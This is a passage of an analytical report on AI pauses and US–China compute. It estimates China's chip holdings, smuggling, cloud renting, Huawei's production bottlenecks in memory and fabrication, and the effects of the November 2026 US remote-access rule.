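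All of these restarts were quick, but they are weak evidence about a pause of a year or more. The companies kept their staff, customers and suppliers, and chips continued to arrive. Each company also decided when it was ready, while its rivals were still training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names market pressure as one factor that will determine how long such efforts last. A legal pause would remove much of that pressure, and companies might also need a government's permission to restart.

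Anthropic's experience with Mythos is a better test of whether a company can win back a model lead. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index. But Anthropic had delayed only a release and kept developing new models in the meantime.

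Anthropic's current delay affects an earlier stage of development. The company has put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says it will wait longer if its security is not good enough by then. Smaller research projects continue, and he expects them to make up for some, but not all, of the lost time. Outsiders may never learn how far the delay set Anthropic back. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the same month. Its stock market prospectus does warn investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

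## How much computing power could China use during a pause?

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to AI chips with about the computing power of 2.8 million Nvidia H100s. They owned a little under two-thirds of this computing power and rented the rest in data centres abroad. American cloud companies owned the equivalent of about 16 million H100s. An American pause would not change these numbers at first, but American developers would have chips they no longer needed for training. China could buy or rent some of those chips if export controls failed.

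### How analysts count the chips

Analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can. The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits, counts as about 0.15 of an H100. The conversion works better for training models than for running them, because running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 has very fast memory and may be better than an H100 at running models. The conversion may overstate the performance of Chinese chips, since nobody outside China has shown that they reach their advertised speed in practice.

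ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources of compute:

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
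| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Company reports give fairly good numbers for legal purchases and Chinese production. Smuggling and renting leave no such records, so the analyst, Aqib Zakaria, chose a plausible range for each unknown quantity, drew 200,000 random combinations and took the median. A single news story can change the result a lot. His median for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after he learned of an alleged plot by executives of Supermicro, an American server maker, to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

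Nick Corvino, writing a day later in ChinaTalk, worked out China's total from the work its chips do. He estimated that serving users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. If chips are actually busy 55% of the time, China needs about 431,000 for this. He added 128,000 for training, then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, which gives 2.8 million. This matches Zakaria's total, but the match depends on the 20% assumption. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

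Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's compute, which implies that Chinese companies own about 2 million in total. Zakaria's count is similar, at 1.8 million without rented chips. The two estimates are only partly independent, because Zakaria took much of his data on legal purchases and Huawei's chips from Epoch.

These estimates describe the end of 2025, and both countries have added many chips since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows the computing power sold worldwide each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year. The ratio between the two countries' computing power is therefore a better guide to late 2026 than the absolute numbers.

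### The sixteen-fold ratio

80,000 Hours writes that the United States as a whole has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, though some people take the ratio as a comparison between the two countries' top labs. 80,000 Hours gives no source for the number and does not say whether it includes rented chips. The number probably comes from the Institute for Progress, whose estimate of how many months a 16-fold advantage is worth also appears in ChinaTalk.

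Published counts show American companies with close to sixteen times as much AI compute as Chinese companies only if they leave out the chips that China rents or smuggles. Epoch AI's count gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI compute and the five largest American cloud companies over 70%. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* includes more American cloud companies and puts their share at about 80%. The ratio falls by more than half once rented and smuggled chips count as Chinese.

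| What the count covers | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips, five largest American cloud companies | over 70% | just over 5% | about 14 to 1 |
| Owned chips, wider group of American cloud companies | about 80% | just over 5% | about 15 to 1 |
| Chips delivered to each country since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |
| All chips that companies can use, including smuggled and rented ones | at most 17.2 million | 2.8 million | at most 6 to 1 |

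The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of five to one. It reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimates that export controls make their compute about 60% more expensive. Together, lower spending and higher prices would give Chinese companies roughly a sixth as much new compute as American ones, close to the bottom row of the table.

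Individual labs are harder to compare, because Chinese labs publish little about their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, including rented chips, and used about half for research and training. That half is more than six times the 128,000 that Corvino estimates were used for training in all of China. The comparison is rough, since he scaled up his number from the training run of one DeepSeek model, V3. But if OpenAI had sixteen times as many H100-equivalents in total as a single Chinese lab, the Chinese lab would have about 106,000, which is quite plausible.

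During a pause, the American advantage in computing power would depend on whether the US government let Chinese companies keep renting chips. If they kept their rented chips, the advantage would be about six to one. If they lost them all, it would be about nine to one, or 16 million chips to the 1.8 million that China owns.

### Buying and smuggling

The chips China buys legally have changed with the American rules. After the first controls on AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data with each other more slowly. Washington restricted both a year later. By then China had bought about 116,000 H800s, which Chinese labs still use for training. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 and sold about 1.5 million before a new licence requirement stopped sales in April 2025.

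In January 2026, the American government approved sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours. Zakaria's count excludes the pending orders. An H200 has the same rated computing power as an H100, so large sales would quickly change the balance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers sales of three million, which would more than double the compute that Chinese companies can use. It estimates that China could not make that much compute itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. As long as the American approval stands, the main obstacle is Beijing's own decision, which it could reverse as soon as a pause gave it a reason to.

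Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI. Nvidia makes these cards for gaming and design work, and they fall just under the export limits. 80,000 Hours does not give their model or speed. If each card were a quarter as fast as an H100, which is only an illustrative guess, a million cards would add 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the H20s did. The cards would probably help more with running models than with training large ones, which needs fast connections between thousands of chips.

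Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first collected indictments and news reports about chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations. Epoch reduced the total to allow for allegations that might be false, then increased it to include undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators find about a quarter. The second method multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number each might sell. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents respectively, and the combined median was 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

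Trade records support the idea that smuggling is large. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Enforcement seems to work when governments try it. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia and Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Owners of smuggled chips also can't get repairs from Nvidia, so they may struggle to keep a large cluster running.

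### Renting

Until November 2026, American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips abroad. Tencent rents from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. The largest uncertainty in Zakaria's estimate is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

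Cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a range based on how much American cloud capacity was left after American labs had rented their share. The true amount is probably much nearer the bottom of that range, since American cloud companies have plenty of other customers.

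Chinese labs could use rented chips in distant data centres for large training runs, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre and the engineers can be anywhere. Zakaria's objection that signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre is therefore weak. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each carried 15 hard drives of training data in their luggage, and they planned to fly home with the finished model. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026).

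Renting largely determines whether most of China's AI computing power comes from American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of that power by the end of 2027, again without giving a source. By Zakaria's numbers, they already provided 68% at the end of 2025, counting legal purchases, smuggling and renting. Without rented chips, the share would be 50%.

The forecast for 2027 is much less certain, because 80,000 Hours made it before Washington restricted chip rentals. If Chinese companies lost half their rented chips and nothing else changed, the American share of China's computing power would fall to about 61%. Large H200 sales would raise that share, and growing Chinese production would lower it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that China's leading AI developers have never relied mainly on domestic chips. American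 chips therefore probably make up a larger share of the compute that trains China's best models than of the country's compute overall.

### The rules of November 2026

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found servers holding about 86,000. The missing 50,000 do not prove smuggling, but Epoch counts them among its allegations. They would provide as much computing power as about 111,000 H100s.

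Four days after his resignation, the Commerce Department published a rule on renting compute, which took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with compute equivalent to more than about 750 H100s. The limit applies to all such customers combined, and data centres that share work over a network count as one.

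Splitting up rentals would be an impractical way to evade the limit, because Chinese companies would need to spread their rented compute over almost 1,400 unconnected data centres to stay below it everywhere. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, a common arrangement, that project alone would use more than three times the limit.

The rule also requires a foreign data centre to get a licence before it starts renting already installed chips to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, or they may face restrictions on future chip purchases. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for qualifying American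 companies. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, are exempt, so a company such as ByteDance could keep some of its rented chips for that purpose.

Earlier in November, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The government's limit is far stricter, since Nvidia's would have let Chinese companies rent almost half of a very large data centre. The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote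 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Bloomberg reported within two weeks of the rule's publication that Asian data centres had spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Moonshot had already scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. The person also said that compute available in China could not make up the shortfall and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has been trying to rent more chips in Europe.

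The evidence from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is less clear. The company had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November. Reuters' sources expected the new limits on compute to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, but they also blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, which began before the rule. These accounts come from unnamed people, and Chinese labs have an interest in making the controls look harmful or their own delays look unavoidable. Still, Moonshot's decision to cancel a large contract is hard to explain if the rule has no effect.

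The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The department had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. A company could use both points to challenge the rule in court, and Washington could also grant licences freely if its relations with Beijing improved.

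### What a pause would change

A pause on training would free a large number of American chips. OpenAI's research and training used about 850,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly as many as Zakaria thinks all Chinese companies together rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, which would look for other customers if the labs cut their orders. Chinese labs would be among the most eager.

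Customers who want to run existing models would take some of the chips freed by a pause. Amazon has said that it will not have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next. Export controls currently cost American companies little, because someone else will buy any chip that doesn't go to China. This would be less true during a pause. Nvidia and the cloud companies would have more to gain from Chinese sales, so they would probably lobby harder against the controls, just as those sales became more dangerous for the American lead.

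The November rule would block only part of this flow. Reuters describes it as covering data centres outside the United States, but most of the freed chips would be inside the country. A government that paused its own developers would also need to limit how much computing power American data centres rent to Chinese companies, and decide whether to withdraw its approval of H200 sales.

Washington could remove rented chips faster than any other part of China's compute. Operators can cut off a customer as soon as a contract or licence ends, and the present rule gives them three months. By Zakaria's numbers, a complete cut-off would reduce the compute available to Chinese companies by 36%, from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million. If Washington had already cut off renting before a pause began, the loss would slow Chinese labs during the pause, but Washington could not use the measure again.

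China would keep the chips inside its borders for years, but their share of the world's compute would shrink if other countries kept buying chips at the present rate. A 9% share would fall below 4% in a year if China added no chips, though it does make its own. A pause that also froze American chip purchases would slow the decline.

China could also get more from the chips it owns. Corvino assumes that only 20% of them are working at any moment, and the rest include chips in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run. If the government saw a pause as an opportunity and put a tenth of all the chips China owns into training, that would add about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than doubling his estimate of the training cluster. The gain would be smaller in practice, because many of these chips are H20s or Chinese chips that are poorly suited to training.

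Electricity would not limit China much while it is short of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs the equivalent of 81,000 H100s on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that rate, all the chips that Chinese companies own would need less than 4 gigawatts, a small load for a country that generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Industry already uses almost two-thirds of China's power, as Qian points out, so the national total overstates what is available for AI. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips.

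## How many AI chips can China make for itself?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together they will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year. China could not yet produce this much on its own, because about two-fifths of that computing power comes from chips with foreign memory.

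One company designs an AI chip's processor, and another prints many copies of it on a silicon disc called a wafer. The share of copies that work is called the yield. A memory maker supplies the chip's memory, and a packaging plant joins the processor and memory into a finished chip. The step with the least capacity limits how many chips can be made, and in China that step is probably memory.

### Designing the processor

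Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, and the gap will widen to about 17 times in 2027 if both companies keep to their plans.

The 950 has less processing power than Huawei's previous best chip, the 910C, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out. Both chips have two pieces of silicon, called dies, but each die is about 665 square millimetres in the 910C and about 400 in the 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because a Chinese factory now has to print them, and a less mature factory produces few working copies of a large die.

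Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its new system joins 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed. In Huawei's system, data for a distant chip crosses shared links that can become congested, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the system.

Huawei's software is also years behind Nvidia's. Its engineers tried to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips but never completed a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Ascend chips are better at running finished models than at training them. DeepSeek reports that the 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, does 30 to 40% of the work of an Nvidia B200, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. A B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s on paper, so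 a 950DT would be worth 0.7 to 0.9 of an H100 for running models.

DeepSeek optimised its V4 model to run on Ascend chips, but American officials say it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). China's own chips probably help its labs catch up mainly by running models for customers, which frees Nvidia chips for training.

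### Printing it without the best machines

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's processors. Lithography machines use light to project the circuit onto the wafer, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC instead uses older machines and prints each fine pattern in several exposures, which takes longer and creates more chances for error.

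SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The Taiwanese company TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it will use for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

SMIC's lack of advanced chipmaking machines limits the quality of each processor more than the number it can make. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative. China can still buy some older ASML machines that can make advanced chips, and Huawei is building its own factories.

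But Huawei cannot have all of SMIC's capacity. SMIC also makes phone processors, and Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, a rival designer, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, while similar processes at TSMC take about three, according to Tom's Hardware. If Huawei ordered extra chips on the first day of a one-year pause, it would have them for only about the last four months.

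In 2025 Epoch AI put SMIC's yield, the share of its dies that work, below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Yield falls sharply with die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws are spread evenly, the yield is e^(−DA), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of flaws per unit of area. In Epoch AI's example, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. With the same density of flaws, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 12%. The formula gives 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for one the size of the 950's, so Huawei had a good reason to shrink the die.

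### Memory

An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right next to the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron make almost all HBM, and the United States banned its sale to China in December 2024.

China's best hope of making its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory. CXMT has three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, but it has little experience of making HBM. No Chinese company can yet produce HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, to Chinese chip designers. Only 20 to 30% of its stacks work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like the older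 HBM3.

CXMT has missed a target before. Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM Roadblock* that the company's HBM3 had slipped to the second half of 2026. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production there.

SemiAnalysis still forecasts a steep rise in the number of wafers CXMT uses for HBM. CXMT used about 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028, which would be only a fifth of CXMT's wafers. CXMT currently has little commercial reason to go faster, because prices of ordinary memory are very high and its gross margin in the first half of 2026 was about 85%. Beijing could order it to convert more lines if a pause made AI chips more urgent, but conversion requires special equipment and CXMT would still need to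 raise its yield.

Huawei has found a partial way around the shortage. The 950PR, the cheaper version of its current chip, has memory that moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half the speed of the 910C's. Huawei designed the chip to read users' prompts, which needs less memory speed than writing the answers. Epoch AI thinks the memory is an ordinary low-power type, probably from CXMT, partly because a photograph shows it too far from the processor to be HBM. Tom's Hardware says it is HBM. Huawei calls it its own HBM and has not disclosed who makes it.

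The shortage has raised prices. Huawei now charges more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At the $20,000 price Epoch had assumed, the B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT. At $37,000, it offers about six times as much. Some companies that ordered a 950DT this autumn, after the US tightened its rules again, will not receive it until the second half of 2027.

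Smuggling covers part of China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). American rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but the limits on a finished package depend on how powerful its processor is. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information, which describes a smuggler who has foreign HBM attached to processors too weak for data centres. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack along the way. A broker in Shenzhen said one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year ago.

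Huawei has also reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and asked some of them to obtain that memory themselves. The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no quantities. If it is right, Huawei doesn't expect to have enough Chinese HBM for its best chip in 2027.

### Packaging

Packaging is a relative strength for China, whose companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Export controls also don't cover most of the tools for joining dies directly to one another. But packaging gets harder as chips grow. Huawei plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process will probably fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies and more dies in each package. One bad connection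 can ruin a package, and the loss is greater when the package contains more silicon.

Huawei's own new HBM design carries the same risk. It bonds a stack of five whole wafers to a control chip, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian-language report on a conference programme. A manufacturer that bonds whole wafers cannot pick out the bad dies first. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of the five-layer stacks would have no bad dies, even with perfect bonding. The conference programme gives no yields.

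### A worked example

The calculation below follows one year of production through each step. It assumes that Huawei gets a tenth of SMIC's advanced wafers, uses only Chinese HBM and makes only 950DTs. The memory supply estimate comes from Patel and colleagues, who expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. The 75% share for Huawei and the 80% packaging yield are Epoch's assumptions.

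| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | a tenth of 60,000 a month | 72,000 a year |
| Processor dies | about 140 per wafer | 10 million |
| Working dies | 35% yield | 3.5 million |
| Processors | two dies per chip | 1.75 million |
| Memory stacks for Huawei | 75% of 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Chips with enough memory | four stacks per chip | 375,000 |
| Finished chips | 80% survive packaging | 300,000 |
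| H100-equivalents | 0.5 per chip | 150,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would be about 150 times Huawei's output. Almost four-fifths of Huawei's processors would have no memory, so Huawei would finish no more chips if SMIC doubled its yield. It would finish twice as many if CXMT doubled its supply of memory stacks.

The example would change if SMIC made far fewer processors. JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with only 800,000 to 850,000 large dies in 2026, according to 3DTested. That is enough silicon for about 740,000 Ascend 950s, while Epoch's estimate for the year requires enough for 1.07 million. On JP Morgan's numbers, SMIC's output would limit production of the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM, while memory would still limit the 950DT.

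### The stockpiles behind today's output

Huawei's actual output is several times larger than in the example because it does not depend only on Chinese HBM. Epoch estimated how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026. The last column converts these chips into H100-equivalents, at about 0.76 for a 910C and 0.5 for a 950. Its total is within 2% of Epoch's 880,000.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
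|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese companies had months of warning before the December 2024 ban on high-bandwidth memory, and they rushed to stockpile about 13 million stacks. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the month between the ban's announcement and its enforcement. Huawei's 910C chip needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026.

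Huawei had a stockpile of processors too. TSMC made almost 3 million Ascend dies for a Chinese company that was secretly buying them for Huawei, in breach of the export controls. Heim estimates that they were equivalent to about a million H100s, slightly more than Zakaria's estimate for all the chips that Chinese companies had made by the end of 2025.

SMIC may therefore have contributed very little to China's supposedly homemade chips. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, which would contain about 2 million dies, fewer than TSMC supplied. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks SMIC may have made few or none of those dies. Patel and colleagues think SMIC made some, and they expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026, so the Ascend 950 is the first real test of SMIC's ability to make AI dies in volume.

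Both stockpiles were one-off gains. Without the 910Cs, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 550,000 H100-equivalents, and most of that would come from the 950PR, which has slower memory.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce, for all Chinese AI chips | 200,000 | | |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
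| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Patel and colleagues, assuming no more foreign HBM | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

Estimates differ partly because some count dies and others count chips. Huawei's 910C contains two dies, so counting dies can make output look twice as large. According to a report on SemiWiki, Huawei planned to distribute up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for at most 800,000 two-die chips.

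The research firm IDC counted just over 300,000 Huawei accelerators delivered to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). The Department of Commerce's figure for the whole of 2025 was therefore too low. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is plausible, but Huawei would have to deliver about 930,000 more in the second half of the year to reach it.

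SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026, once the foreign HBM ran out. It dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models, but Huawei then designed half of its 2026 output around slower memory. Forecasts that treat the current bottleneck as fixed can go wrong in the same way. However, the extra chips were weaker, so by the conversions above, Huawei's output rose by about 90% in chips from 2025 to 2026 but by only about 60% in computing power.

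American officials' views of China's chipmaking have varied. In June 2025, the Department of Commerce described Chinese output as very small. Six months later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the administration allowed H200 sales partly because it was concerned that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. In the median case of the Council's own analysis, which argues for strict controls, Huawei's output falls from under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2027.

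Chinese companies describe faster progress. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company estimates that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that nobody has verified this. IDC's figures put Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, with 678,000 chips to Huawei's 572,000. Huawei has also moved up the launch of the 960DT by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The earlier launch will not mean many more chips if customers have to find smuggled memory for them.

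### Two claims about Chinese output

80,000 Hours says that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips. This matches Epoch's estimate that 240,000 of 1.5 million chips have Chinese HBM, but it doesn't count the slower memory in the 950PR. If that memory also comes from CXMT, about two-thirds of Huawei's chips contain Chinese memory. Even for HBM, 16% may be too high, because Tom's Hardware says that no Chinese company makes it in volume.

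80,000 Hours also says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. American companies design these chips, but TSMC makes Nvidia's, with mostly South Korean memory. The multiple depends on which Chinese chips count:

| Huawei chips included, 2026 | H100-equivalents | Nvidia's output as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 880,000 | 26 |
| Those with Chinese memory of any kind | 500,000 | 46 |
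| Those with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | about 190 |

The American lead is close to 50-fold over the chips China could make with its own memory, and about half that over everything Huawei will actually produce. Huawei makes roughly 80% of China's AI computing power, so including its Chinese rivals would lower the second figure to about 21-fold. Including Google's and AMD's chips on the American side would raise it again.

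The Institute for Progress separately estimated a similar range. It expected the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, which is 43 to 111 times the 62,000 to 160,000 it expected from Huawei, according to the Hudson Institute. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, the American total is 17 million H100-equivalents, not far from Epoch's 23 million for Nvidia. The Institute for Progress and Epoch disagree much more about Huawei, for which the Institute for Progress's highest estimate is less than half of Epoch's.

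### What could change during a pause

Within one or two years, China could increase its AI chip output mainly by getting more from factories it already has or is about to finish. If CXMT raised its HBM yield from 25% to 50%, it would make twice as many stacks from the same wafers. CXMT also plans to open an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai at the end of 2026 and a large memory factory there in 2027. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Epoch expects its output to grow to just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's.

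China might therefore make roughly 2 million H100-equivalents during a pause covering 2027 and 2028, if Huawei also kept producing chips with slower memory at the 2026 rate. This estimate is rough because Epoch gives no separate number for 2027 and Huawei's roadmap has no slower-memory chips after the 950PR. The total would be slightly more than all the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, but far less than American cloud companies are adding each year.

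More smuggling could raise China's total within the same period, but it would be expensive. Epoch calculated that Huawei could reach 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied, but considered this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte. If the broker's $4,000 unit holds 24 to 36 gigabytes, the price in Shenzhen is now between $110 and $170 a gigabyte, and the same memory would cost several hundred billion dollars.

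New chipmaking capacity takes years to build, as CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes, so factories that China started after a pause began would come too late to affect a short one. Chinese lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light will probably not be ready until after 2030. Huawei's alternative is LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of processor circuits. Huawei already does this in a phone chip but does not plan to do it in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Heat and flaws are much harder to control in a large AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that about half of two-layer stacks of phone processors would work, compared with about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies, even before any losses in bonding.

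China could make far more AI chips within five to ten years. American Affairs (2026) predicts that Chinese chipmaking equipment will have a "dramatic impact" on the global industry by the end of the decade. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, China uses 18 times as many wafers for HBM in 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about as many as American cloud companies owned in total at the end of 2025. Nvidia's output in 2028 would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030. But if a long pause also stopped American companies from buying chips, China could begin to close the gap in total computing power in the early 2030s.

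## How much does China's progress depend on American models?

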